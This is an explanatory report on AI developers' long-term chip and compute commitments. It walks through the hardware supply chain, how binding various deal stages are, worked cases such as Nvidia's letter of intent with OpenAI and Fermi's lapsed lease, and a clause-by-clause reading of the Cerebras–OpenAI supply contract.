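# Chip purchase commitments by AI developers: who gets computing power, who gains leverage, and how the deals could be governed

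## How AI developers obtain chips and why they order years ahead

Chip purchase commitments are agreements by which developers of artificial intelligence (AI) reserve computing hardware before it is built. The buyers include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The hardware is mainly accelerators, chips that perform the calculations AI models need: graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD, tensor processing units (TPUs) from Google, and Trainium chips from Amazon. The industry uses the word "compute" for both computing power and the hardware that supplies it. Some commitments are letters of intent, which usually don't oblige the buyer to buy. Others fix payments for up to twenty years, and in some the chip maker lends money to its customer or gives it shares.

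AI developers' purchase commitments are large even compared with their income. Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, when it amended its share prospectus on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Four such quarters would bring in about $67 billion, a little less than the payments due, although revenue had grown 45 percent in three months. Developers commit so much so early because of the supply chain.

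### From chip design to data centre

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design accelerators and pay other companies to manufacture them. Broadcom, a chip company, helps customers turn their designs into products, including Google's TPUs and accelerators that OpenAI designs. According to Outlook Business, OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that they plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of the OpenAI accelerators, starting in the second half of 2026 and continuing through 2029.

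The most advanced chips are made largely by one foundry, the Taiwanese company TSMC. In 2026 Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X are all moving to TSMC's N3 production process. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI would take 86 percent of N3 output in 2027, up from just under 60 percent in 2026. TSMC must build and equip new cleanrooms before output can rise much, and SemiAnalysis expected supply to fall short of demand for at least two years. Until then, the main source of extra wafers (the silicon discs that a foundry cuts into chips) is the phone industry. Redirecting a quarter of the N3 wafers that now go into smartphones would yield roughly 700,000 more Rubin GPUs.

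An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The three companies that make it are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, so shifting production to HBM reduces the supply of memory for other computers. SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). If that is right, new memory plants will take about four years to catch up with demand.

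Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. AI GPUs usually use TSMC's version, called CoWoS. All of TSMC's packaging capacity is in Taiwan, and the company flies wafers there from its Arizona plant, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*. That article cites Taiwanese press reports that monthly capacity will double from 130,000 wafers at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* suggest faster growth, from about 106,000 wafers in 2026 to a target of 227,000 in 2027. TSMC has not confirmed either forecast in these accounts. Packaging machines now take up to eight months to arrive, compared with the three to six months that used to be normal. Intel, Amkor and ASE offer alternatives on a smaller scale, and Nvidia is paying to expand some of them. Its agreements with Amkor total almost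 $3 billion, as Hardwareluxx reported in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026).

Server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Dell then mount the packaged chips in racks with processors, network links and liquid cooling. Installation is faster than all the earlier steps. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers brought the new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026).

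The racks need a building with a power connection, which again takes years. In Ohio, for example, SB Energy is developing a campus of about 4.25 gigawatts in nine buildings, which OpenAI will lease for 20 years. According to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026), Nvidia granted guarantees for the project in August 2026 and expects the first to take effect in its fiscal year 2029, when a building is completed. That fiscal year runs from about February 2028 to January 2029, so the first building should open between one and a half and two and a half years after the guarantee. Planning and permits will have taken more time before the guarantee.

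The last company in the supply chain before the developer is often a cloud provider, which runs data centres and sells access to their computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the largest. Smaller firms that specialise in AI hardware, such as Nscale and Lambda, are called neoclouds.

### Buying, leasing and renting

A developer can own accelerators, lease them from an owner, or rent capacity from a cloud provider.

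| Route | Who owns the chips | Who runs them |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The developer | The developer, or a contractor in a leased building |
| Lease | A finance company or infrastructure partner | Usually a data-centre partner, for the developer's use |
| Cloud rental | The cloud provider, or a company that leases to it | The cloud provider |

A developer that buys chips outright has the most control over them, but it bears the loss if newer chips make them obsolete. OpenAI has rented Google's chips since 2025 and is reportedly planning to buy Google's TPUs. Outlook Business attributes the report to The Information, a technology news site, and neither OpenAI nor Google has disclosed terms.

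Anthropic leases far more than it buys. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were reportedly raising roughly $36 billion of debt for a special-purpose company, one that exists only to hold particular assets, which buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic (Augment, *Anthropic's S-1*). Anthropic has since begun a wider programme, Anthropic Direct, in which partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres. Anthropic leases the compute for five years at a total rent of $125.2 billion before interest (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026).

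Anthropic still rents much of its computing power from cloud providers. According to the Wall Street Journal's reading of the prospectus, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic must pay $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's and $31 billion for Microsoft's, "regardless of actual usage". It also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from Nscale and Lambda. Other agreements give it access to up to $120.5 billion of compute on SpaceX's GPUs through 2029, according to Forlini.

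A record of chip sales would not show which developer uses chips that are leased or rented through the cloud. It would list SpaceX, Google and a few finance companies as the holders of hardware that Anthropic uses. Anyone who wants to know how much compute a developer controls also has to look at leases and cloud contracts.

### Why contracts count gigawatts

Developers and suppliers now measure large deals in electrical power. A count of chips would mean little over a ten-year contract, because the chips for its later years do not exist yet and one accelerator may do several times the work of another. Available power also limits how much computing a site can run, and pricing by the megawatt lets buyers compare suppliers. Recent rentals of Vera Rubin capacity cost about $16 million per megawatt a year, compared with about $2 million for a building with power but no chips, according to 22V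 Research (2026). At those prices, a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) would rent for about $16 billion a year with chips and $2 billion without.

Turning a gigawatt into a number of accelerators takes four inputs. Let *P* be the power of the whole site, *f* the ratio of site power to the power that reaches the computing equipment, *s* the share of equipment power that networking and storage use, *r* the power of one rack and *n* the accelerators in it. Then

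number of accelerators = (*P* ÷ *f*) × (1 − *s*) ÷ *r* × *n*.

The calculation uses a rack with 72 accelerators that draws 120 kilowatts, which is about the rating of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, from the generation before Vera Rubin. It adds 25% of equipment power for cooling and electrical losses (*f* = 1.25) and 10% for networking and storage outside the racks (*s* = 0.1). Both percentages are assumptions, and actual values vary by site.

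- One gigawatt is 1,000,000 kilowatts. Dividing by 1.25 leaves 800,000 kilowatts for equipment.
- Networking and storage take 80,000 of these, which leaves 720,000 for the racks.
- At 120 kilowatts each, that powers 6,000 racks, or 432,000 accelerators.

The total depends heavily on how much power each rack draws and how the parties define a gigawatt. If a rack drew 200 kilowatts, the total would fall to 259,200 accelerators, each presumably more capable. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that the successor system, Vera Rubin NVL72, had shipped, so an assessor of a current contract should use the data sheet for the system that the contract names. If the parties count only the power used by the computing equipment and exclude cooling, the same number of gigawatts means 540,000 of the older accelerators, a quarter more than the original estimate.

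Prices per gigawatt also help to test an announcement. In April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's cloud for up to five gigawatts, according to Augment. If Anthropic used all five gigawatts for the full ten years, that would be about $2 billion per gigawatt a year, roughly the price of a data center without chips. Amazon's Trainium chips may well cost less than Nvidia's, but they are unlikely to cost that much less. More likely, five gigawatts is a ceiling that Anthropic would approach late in the term, and it would pay more than it has committed if it did.

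### Why buyer and supplier both commit early

Ordering early lets a buyer reserve production capacity before it runs out. TSMC allocates production based on its customers' annual forecasts, so a late request competes for capacity that others have already claimed. Early in 2026, TSMC reportedly refused extra production to both Nvidia and Broadcom (Maruccia, *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*). A developer cannot expect extra chips from Nvidia at short notice if Nvidia cannot get more wafers.

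Ordering early can also hold down the price. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors in November 2026 that the company had honoured existing purchase orders while its own costs rose, and that new pricing would start in the next fiscal year. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware. Customers who ordered before costs rose are getting part of that difference.

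A developer cannot decide how many chips to order just by waiting to see what its customers want. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Most of it went to research and development, so orders for 2028 rest partly on a guess about how much compute that year's models will take to train.

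Chip suppliers want commitments from their customers because they have made commitments to their own suppliers. By late October 2026, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $119 billion six months earlier. Tom's Hardware attributes the latest rise mainly to multi-year memory contracts. About $203 billion of the total falls in the fiscal year that starts in early 2027. A chip maker with firm orders can make commitments of that size with more confidence, and a foundry or memory maker has better grounds to build capacity. Micron has obtained $32 billion of financial pledges from customers under its long-term agreements, according to The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*. Lenders look for the same assurance. A data centre owner can borrow against a tenant's promise to pay for years. Global Data Center Hub points out that Anthropic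 obtains buildings and chips this way without initially putting them on its own balance sheet.

A buyer who fears a shortage has reason to reserve more than it needs, so order totals are better evidence of that fear than of what the buyer will use. Suppliers may then build for demand that never comes. TSMC had idle lines after the pandemic-era boom in electronics, and Maruccia suggests that this could happen again if AI customers ran out of money.

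### How short supply is in late 2026

Much of the evidence of scarcity comes from sellers, who benefit when customers believe supply is short. SK Hynix announced in October 2026 that its memory was sold out until 2029, according to The Standard's *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit* (2026). Signed agreements with 14 customers covered only a little more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company was also counting demand still under negotiation, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026).

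Profits are harder to exaggerate, and they also suggest that demand exceeds supply. SK Hynix earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on quarterly revenue of 104.6 trillion won, a margin of about 80 percent. By the start of October, Micron had committed more than three quarters of its planned output for fiscal 2027, and buyers were already asking for 2028 output, The Tribune reported. Kress said that demand for the chips themselves still exceeded supply. TSMC was reportedly considering a 20 percent price rise for packaging. It had also stopped negotiating prices with its equipment suppliers and placed orders at existing prices to get machines sooner, according to Tom's Hardware.

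Power is also scarce, and the wait for it depends on permits and grid rules as much as on factories. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity in the United States, ordered all six grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, as IBTimes UK reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Anthropic warned investors that permits, lawsuits and missing equipment could delay connections, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). ABC Color reported that Kress named land, power and building shells as the priority for Nvidia's future financing deals. At the prices above, a building with power costs an eighth of the rent for the same building filled with chips, but the chips cannot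 run without it.

### Questions to ask of a deal

The answers to the first questions below limit the possible answers to the later ones. For example, a non-binding letter creates no obligation to pay, so a pause could not trigger a payment under it.

1. Does the document oblige anyone to buy or sell? OpenAI's letter of intent with the chip startup Rain AI shows how little a signature may settle.
2. What must each side deliver and pay, by which date, and who can cancel? OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, a maker of very large single-wafer processors, allows a reading clause by clause.
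3. If the chip maker gives its customer shares, what are they worth and what must the customer do to earn them?
4. Who lends or guarantees the money, and who pays if the developer cannot?
5. Once both sides have invested, which of them could more easily go elsewhere?
6. Does the deal keep chips, or inputs such as the memory that OpenAI has moved to reserve, away from competitors?
7. What would the developer still owe if it paused training or delayed a model?
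8. Could a government learn of the order in time to act on it, and from whom?
9. At which point between the foundry and the cloud contract could a government restrict or redirect the compute, and under what legal power?

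## Telling a letter of intent from a binding order

A chip deal usually goes through several documents before any hardware arrives, and the companies may announce it at any stage. A headline figure may therefore refer to a plan that either side can drop or a debt that the buyer must pay. The table lists the usual stages from least to most binding.

| Stage | What it obliges | Typical wording | Where to look |
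|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | No purchase or sale | "plans", "intends", "up to" | Press releases, interviews |
| Letter of intent | Usually no purchase or sale, though some side clauses may bind | "non-binding", "subject to definitive agreements" | Press releases, risk sections of company reports |
| Framework agreement | General terms for later orders, and a purchase only if it sets a minimum | "master agreement" | Documents attached to company filings |
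| Binding contract | Delivery and payment, once any conditions are met | "definitive agreement", "executed", "effective" | Attached documents, totals of future obligations |
| Purchase order | A stated quantity at a stated price, once the supplier accepts | "non-cancellable" | Buyer's purchase obligations, supplier's order backlog |
| Payment | Nothing more for the sum paid, which may be refundable | "prepayment", "deposit" | Cash flow statements |

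Readers can easily overestimate how much a framework agreement obliges the buyer to purchase. If an agreement covers up to six gigawatts of chips but sets a minimum order of one gigawatt, the buyer has to pay only for that one gigawatt and may never order the other five.

Nvidia can also be bound to its suppliers before a customer has signed a contract to buy its chips. Its commitments to suppliers are often non-cancellable and prepaid, according to *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed* (Roytburg, 2025). If the customer then drops its plan, Nvidia may be left with unsold stock or cancellation penalties.

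### Clauses that bind inside a non-binding letter

A letter of intent can bind the parties on some points without committing them to the purchase. A confidentiality clause bars each side from revealing the other's prices or chip designs. An exclusivity clause bars one or both sides from negotiating with competitors for a set period. This is a bigger concession for a startup than for a large buyer, because a startup may run out of cash while it waits. A well-drafted letter lists the binding clauses and states that the rest are non-binding.

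A promise to negotiate in good faith is harder to judge. It does not oblige the parties to reach a deal, but in some places a party that negotiates in bad faith can owe a great deal of money. In *SIGA Technologies v. PharmAthene* (2013), two drug companies had agreed to negotiate a licence in good faith, based on a term sheet labelled "Non Binding Terms", but SIGA later demanded much better terms for itself. The Delaware Supreme Court held that PharmAthene could recover the profits it had expected if the two would have reached a deal had SIGA negotiated in good faith. The eventual award exceeded $100 million. English courts have been much less willing to enforce a promise to negotiate, so an assessor should check which law governs the letter.

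### OpenAI's letter to Rain AI

Rain AI, a startup founded in 2017, set out to build chips that calculate close to where they store data. Moving data between a processor and separate memory takes time and power. Sam Altman invested in Rain's first funding round in 2018. The next year, OpenAI signed a non-binding letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips once they became available, according to The Information. Altman was OpenAI's chief executive when it signed the letter, the trade publication DCD noted.

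The letter became public in late 2023, when WIRED obtained a copy along with documents that Rain had given investors. OODA Loop, which summarised WIRED's report, put Altman's personal investment in Rain at more than $1 million. Some headlines, such as The Decoder's *OpenAI to buy neuromorphic AI chips for $51 million*, made the letter sound like an order, although The Decoder's article calls it non-binding. Rain was then promising its first hardware for October 2024.

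Rain benefited from the letter long before it had a chip to sell. Its investor documents cited the letter and Altman's stake as reasons to back the company. *OpenAI Committed to Buying $51 Million of AI Chips From a Startup*, a WIRED article reposted by AIPressRoom, says that Rain had raised $33 million in total by April 2022, at a valuation of $90 million before the new money. The possible $51 million order was worth about one and a half times what Rain had raised. It is unclear how much of the valuation came from the letter, since Rain offered investors other evidence too, at one point claiming to be in advanced talks with Google, Oracle, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

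OpenAI got much less from the letter. The purchase depended on a successful pilot of the chips, a person with knowledge of the agreement told The Information, and OpenAI never bought any. Rain later tried to sell the whole company but found no buyer, and almost all its employees left. OpenAI considered buying Rain during that search but ended up buying only some of its patents. That was a separate purchase years after the letter, so the patents were not a return on it.

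The pilot condition was sensible because a buyer should not promise to pay for an untested chip, and a conditional letter can encourage a new supplier at little expense. The risk was to investors who treated the $51 million as likely revenue. They needed to know what the pilot had to prove and whether OpenAI could decline to buy even if the chips passed.

Altman had a conflict of interest because he ran the possible buyer and owned part of the seller. The letter could help Rain raise money at a higher valuation, which would raise the paper value of his shares without OpenAI spending anything. A board that reviews only large payments would miss a letter like this. Rain presented Altman's investment and OpenAI's letter as two points in its favour, so investors had reason to be careful about counting the same endorsement twice.

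Altman does not appear to have gained much, since Rain all but closed and OpenAI did not rescue it. The Information treats the case as evidence that his investment in a startup does not guarantee much help from OpenAI. The decision could still have been improper, depending on whether Altman told the board about his stake, whether people without a stake made the decision, and whether OpenAI's engineers had technical reasons for choosing Rain. The same questions apply to OpenAI's larger contract with Cerebras, another company in which Altman has invested. A buyer that signs a letter of intent can also limit the harm by requiring the startup to show investors the letter's conditions whenever it cites the amount.

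### Nvidia's $100 billion letter

On 22 September 2025, Nvidia announced a letter of intent with OpenAI to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (NVIDIA, 2025). According to the release, Nvidia "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in OpenAI, in stages as each gigawatt came into use. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, and the companies expected to settle the details within weeks. Bloomberg called it a deal in its headline, *Nvidia, OpenAI Make $100 Billion Deal to Build Data Centers* (2025), but mentioned the letter of intent in the text. Nvidia's shares rose 4 percent.

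Nvidia was more cautious in its next quarterly report, warning that there was "no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements" with OpenAI, as quoted in Newsio's *Nvidia says there’s no assurance of final agreement with OpenAI* (2025). Nvidia used similar wording for its planned investments in Anthropic and Intel, so the warning shows which deals were still incomplete, but not which would fail.

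In December, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, gave stronger evidence. She told investors that the companies still had no definitive agreement and that Nvidia had left the new arrangement out of its forecast of roughly $500 billion in demand for 2025 and 2026, Roytburg reported. Outsiders have little reason to count a deal that the supplier leaves out of its own forecast. OpenAI was still using Nvidia chips, but it got them through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

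The investment then changed several times in a few weeks. On 1 February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). Two days later Bloomberg's *Nvidia Nears Deal to Invest $20 Billion in OpenAI Round* (2026) reported that Nvidia was close to investing $20 billion, though the terms could still change. By 20 February the Financial Times was reporting $30 billion in exchange for OpenAI shares, according to Kumar's *Why Nvidia scrapped its $100 bn OpenAI deal for a $30bn investment*. The original plan, for ten instalments of $10 billion, never became a contract.

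Even then, Nvidia said in its annual report only that it was "finalizing an investment and partnership agreement with OpenAI" and might not complete one, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). OpenAI announced the $30 billion on 27 February as part of a larger funding round. In early March, Huang said the full $100 billion was probably "not in the cards", partly because OpenAI was preparing to go public.

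Accounts differ on whether the new deal included chips. Money.bg's *Nvidia имаше ангажимент за $100 милиарда към OpenAI. Ето как се измъкна* says the investment does not require OpenAI to buy Nvidia's products. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) says OpenAI made binding commitments to use Vera Rubin hardware alongside the investment. Both could be right if the share purchase and the hardware contracts are separate. An assessor would need the hardware contracts to count any gigawatts, because the share purchase does not show how many chips OpenAI must take or when.

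### What filings add

Companies listed in the United States generally have to disclose a major contract within four business days if it falls outside their ordinary business. The rule covers enforceable obligations, so a non-binding letter does not trigger it. A missing disclosure is weaker evidence than a filed one, because a chip maker can treat most chip sales as ordinary business. If there is no disclosure, the assessor should check both sides' quarterly reports, though the supplier's may be the only ones available if the developer is private and publishes no accounts.

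Nvidia's support for OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio shows that a signed contract can leave open whether anyone has ordered chips. NVIDIA (2026) attached an agreement to its August 2026 quarterly report as Exhibit 10.1. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* identifies it as a signed guaranty and reports that Nvidia's total liability under the related guaranties is capped at $105 billion. The documents bind Nvidia to cover certain losses on the project, but they do not show that OpenAI has ordered 4.25 gigawatts of chips to fill it.

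In the same month, Nvidia announced partnerships with Apollo, Blackstone and other investment firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. That is almost five times the Ohio cap, but Nvidia described the plan as "subject to definitive agreements". An assessor should give more weight to the Ohio cap, because Nvidia has signed for it.

### A binding lease that never took effect

A signed contract can still fail before either side has to carry it out. Fermi, which is developing a power and data-centre campus in Texas, announced its "first binding customer lease" on 10 August 2026. The tenant was TensorWave, a cloud provider that uses only AMD chips. Fermi (2026) said the lease covered 222 megawatts and would bring in about $6.5 billion over 15 years. Fermi's shares closed about 22 percent higher the next day, according to International Business Times' *Fermi Inc Shares Jump 22%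 On First Binding Lease*.

The announcement also mentioned "customary conditions", including guaranties and financing. These were large gaps for a company with no revenue. In September the parties extended the deadline to 31 October while they continued to discuss the guaranties, according to Fermi. They missed the new deadline too. On 3 November Fermi listed what the lease still required:

- work documents and guaranties signed by the parties
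- an agreed operating schedule and service standard
- board approvals
- enough project finance to pay for construction

The signed lease would take effect only once the parties met or waived these conditions. Nine days later, Fermi announced that they had ended it, along with a related credit support agreement from AMD. ServerNews calls the lease preliminary, which describes its practical state better than Fermi's word "binding" did, because Fermi could not yet make TensorWave pay rent.

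Both companies soon announced other deals. ServerNews reported that TensorWave had agreed to provide OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD capacity for six years, with the first due in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. TensorWave will spread the chips across several data centres. The chips therefore still had a customer after the loss of one building.

Fermi found a large cloud company that wants 600 megawatts. The Financial Times named the customer as Amazon, according to Ashraf's *FRMI Stock Clocks Best Day Ever After Report Names Amazon*. Fermi says the customer has signed a $200 million prepayment agreement and a $15 million agreement for early site work, although they have not finalised a lease. The prepayment is better evidence of serious interest than a letter of intent alone, but it does not reserve 600 megawatts for 15 years. Even a funding agreement can fall through,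 as happened when an earlier prospective tenant pulled out of a $150 million agreement with Fermi.

### Which deals to count

An assessor estimating how much compute a developer will have should count capacity in full only if three things are true. First, a contract obliges the supplier to deliver the capacity and the developer to pay for it. Second, the parties have met or waived the contract's conditions. Third, the contract states an amount and a delivery date that the supplier can plausibly meet, with a powered building ready for the chips. Take-or-pay terms, which require the developer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, strengthen the case for counting it in full.

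Many deals are only partly binding, and only the binding part belongs in the total. If a contract sets a minimum and an upper limit, the minimum counts. If the first phase has taken effect but later phases still need financing, the first phase counts and the later ones belong in a separate list of conditional purchases. A capacity option, which lets the developer buy more without obliging it to, stays out of the total until the developer uses it.

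Suppose a deal is announced as "up to six gigawatts", but the contract commits the developer to only two, of which 0.5 still awaits financing, and gives it an option on four more. The assessor should count 1.5 gigawatts, list 0.5 as conditional and leave out the other four. Without a good record of how similar deals turned out, the assessor should not multiply each part by a probability and add up the results, because the probabilities would be guesses and a single total would hide them.

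A total of purchase commitments should exclude letters of intent, including letters to reserve parts, such as those OpenAI has used for memory. It should also exclude plans reported by unnamed sources and contracts that have ended. The excluded items can still be useful as early signs of what a developer wants to build, so they are worth recording separately.

Applied to the cases above, the test gives these results.

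| Deal | State in November 2026 | Capacity to count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Rain AI, $51 million of chips | No purchase, and Rain has all but closed | None |
| Nvidia and OpenAI, 10 gigawatts | The letter never became a contract | None from the letter; count any later hardware contracts on their own terms |
| Fermi and TensorWave, 222 megawatts | Ended before the lease took effect | None |
| Fermi and its unnamed customer, 600 megawatts | Prepayment agreement, but no lease | None yet; list as conditional |
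| TensorWave and OpenAI, 457 megawatts | Agreement announced, with delivery in 2027 and early 2028 | Up to 457 megawatts, phased by delivery date, once the assessor has checked the conditions |

Adding deals together can count the same chips twice. ServerNews describes TensorWave's agreement with OpenAI as part of OpenAI's previously announced partnership with AMD, which covers up to six gigawatts. If so, the AMD figure already includes TensorWave's 457 megawatts. A lease for the building that houses those chips would not add any compute either. The safest way to count is to start with the chips and match each group to one building and one final user.

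Each entry also needs a date, because these deals can change or end within months. The Nvidia investment went from $100 billion to a reported $20 billion and then to $30 billion in less than six months, and Fermi's lease lasted about three months. An assessor should recheck the list whenever either party files a quarterly report or a contract deadline passes.

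## Reading a supply contract clause by clause

When Cerebras went public in May 2026, it had to describe its contract with OpenAI to investors. Cerebras, based in California, makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer. OpenAI wants Cerebras machines for inference (running a trained model to answer requests) because they produce answers unusually fast. The companies signed a master relationship agreement in December 2025 and announced the deal the next month.

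Cerebras's prospectus of 13 May 2026 is the best evidence of the terms, because investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus. It only summarises the contract, so an assessor who needs the exact wording can look for the agreement among the documents attached to the company's filings. Companies may black out prices and other sensitive terms in those copies.

| Clause | Main term | Evidence |
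|---|---|---|
| Volume | 750 megawatts, in stages through 2028 | Prospectus, joint statement of January 2026 |
| Price | More than $20 billion | Prospectus |
| Payment | Take-or-pay, once Cerebras meets delivery and performance conditions | Prospectus |
| Option | A further 1.25 gigawatts by 2030 | Press accounts of the filing |
| Termination | OpenAI may end part or all of the agreement over late delivery or poor service | Prospectus |
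| Loan | $1 billion from OpenAI to Cerebras at 6 percent interest | Prospectus |
| Warrant | 33,445,026 non-voting shares at $0.00001 each | Prospectus |
| Exclusivity | Limits on Cerebras's dealings with named competitors of OpenAI | Prospectus |

For each clause, an assessor should ask who loses money if things go badly, who gains a say over capacity that does not exist yet, and what happens after a breach.

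### Volume and the delivery schedule

The companies said in January that they would build the 750 megawatts of capacity in stages "through 2028" and that Cerebras would host it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). The prospectus mentions an "initial 250 MW", which Cerebras delivers in several tranches. Claw Times, a little-known news site, reports a schedule of 250 megawatts a year from 2026 to 2028. That adds up to the announced 750 megawatts, but an assessor should check the later dates against the contract before relying on them.

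Each tranche has a deadline, and if a landlord finishes a building late, Cerebras is in breach of its contract with OpenAI. Cerebras must also spread the capacity over a specified number of data centres, put a minimum amount on each campus and meet standards for physical security and cybersecurity. These conditions help protect OpenAI from a single large outage and from having its capacity scattered across small sites. They also give OpenAI a say over where Cerebras builds. Cerebras's management called the competition for data-centre space a "dog fight", Converge Digest reported.

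OpenAI can also influence how it receives the capacity. Cerebras told investors that its mix of hardware and cloud revenue would depend partly on how OpenAI chose to take delivery. Under a hosted service, Cerebras keeps the machines. If OpenAI took some of them into its own data centres, Cerebras would need to find fewer sites, but OpenAI would gain physical control of the chips.

OpenAI's order takes up much of the capacity Cerebras can offer. By November 2026 Cerebras had secured about 700 gross megawatts of data-centre capacity for delivery by the end of 2027, according to Zacks' *CBRS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates, Revenues Rise on Strong Cloud Growth*. If OpenAI is due 500 megawatts by then, as the schedule in Claw Times implies, its share is about 71 percent. The share could be higher if the contract counts only equipment power. At 1.25 megawatts of site power per megawatt of equipment,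 700 gross megawatts support only 560 megawatts of equipment, and OpenAI's share would be 89 percent.

### What $26.7 million a megawatt buys

Dividing $20 billion by 750 megawatts gives about $26.7 million a megawatt. The first press estimate came in January, when people familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that it was worth more than $10 billion, or about $13.3 million a megawatt. Both totals are minimums, so they do not strictly conflict, but an assessor who relied on the January figure would have estimated half the price.

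The $26.7 million price covers a service, so it is not comparable with a hardware price. Under its cloud model, Cerebras keeps the machines, secures the buildings and power, and runs the system, while the customer pays for access over time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras shares plunge nearly 20% after missing earnings expectations*. A buyer of chips alone pays separately for the building, electricity and staff.

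It also covers several years of use. The annual cost depends on how long OpenAI keeps each tranche, so the table shows it for three assumed terms.

| Assumed term of each tranche | Price per megawatt a year |
|---|---|
| Three years | $8.9 million |
| Four years | $6.7 million |
| Five years | $5.3 million |

Even the highest of these is little more than half of the $16 million that 22V Research gives for recent rentals of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Part of the gap may reflect timing, since OpenAI agreed its price in 2025 and Zacks reports that Cerebras has charged more on new business. The comparison does not show that OpenAI got a bargain, because a megawatt of Cerebras machines does a different amount of work from a megawatt of Nvidia machines, and their relative value depends on the model and on how much users will pay for speed.

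Data-centre costs are the largest uncertainty in the price. Cerebras expected to start recording "pass through" data-centre costs, which it pays first and then charges to the customer, as revenue because of an agreement with one customer, whom it did not name in that passage. If that customer is OpenAI and these costs come on top of the $20 billion, OpenAI bears the risk that rents and electricity prices rise. If the $20 billion already includes them, a fixed price would leave that risk with Cerebras. The difference would be about $1.5 billion a year once all 750 megawatts were running, at 22V Research's price of $2 million a megawatt for a powered building without chips.

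### How take-or-pay works

If Cerebras delivers a tranche of 100 megawatts and OpenAI uses only 40, a take-or-pay clause still requires OpenAI to pay for all 100. If Cerebras delivers only 80, OpenAI does not have to pay for the missing 20. Cerebras says the take-or-pay commitments apply only if it meets deadlines and performance obligations. OpenAI therefore bears the risk that its products attract too few users, and Cerebras bears the risk that it cannot build in time. If OpenAI refused to pay for capacity that met the conditions, Cerebras could claim the money as a debt or as damages.

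In practice, the promise is worth only what OpenAI can pay. Cerebras warns investors that customers may ask to revise long-term contracts when their circumstances change. A supplier that expects much of its revenue from one customer may prefer a smaller payment to a lawsuit, even if it has a strong legal claim.

The promise also ends with the contract's initial term. OpenAI can renew its capacity but doesn't have to, while Cerebras's own data-centre leases usually run longer than its customer contracts and are hard to end early. If OpenAI leaves, Cerebras must find another customer for the machines while still paying for the buildings. OpenAI can use that risk to ask for a lower price at renewal.

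An assessor should also check whether OpenAI may resell capacity it does not use. A right to resell would make it cheaper to order too much. It would also let another company use the chips while the contract still named OpenAI as the customer.

### The option on 1.25 gigawatts

OpenAI may buy a further 1.25 gigawatts by 2030, according to Machine Herald (2026), which cites the technology site SiliconANGLE. An AI model wrote the Machine Herald article, so it is weak evidence by itself, but Tom's Hardware gives the same figure. At the price of the first 750 megawatts, the extra capacity would cost about $33.3 billion, bringing the total to $53.3 billion, though the contract may set a different price for it.

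If the option fixes a price and compute becomes scarcer, OpenAI can buy below the market rate. If compute becomes cheaper, OpenAI can let the option lapse and buy elsewhere. Cerebras earns nothing from capacity that OpenAI doesn't order, yet it has to decide how many sites and wafers to secure before it knows whether OpenAI will use the option.

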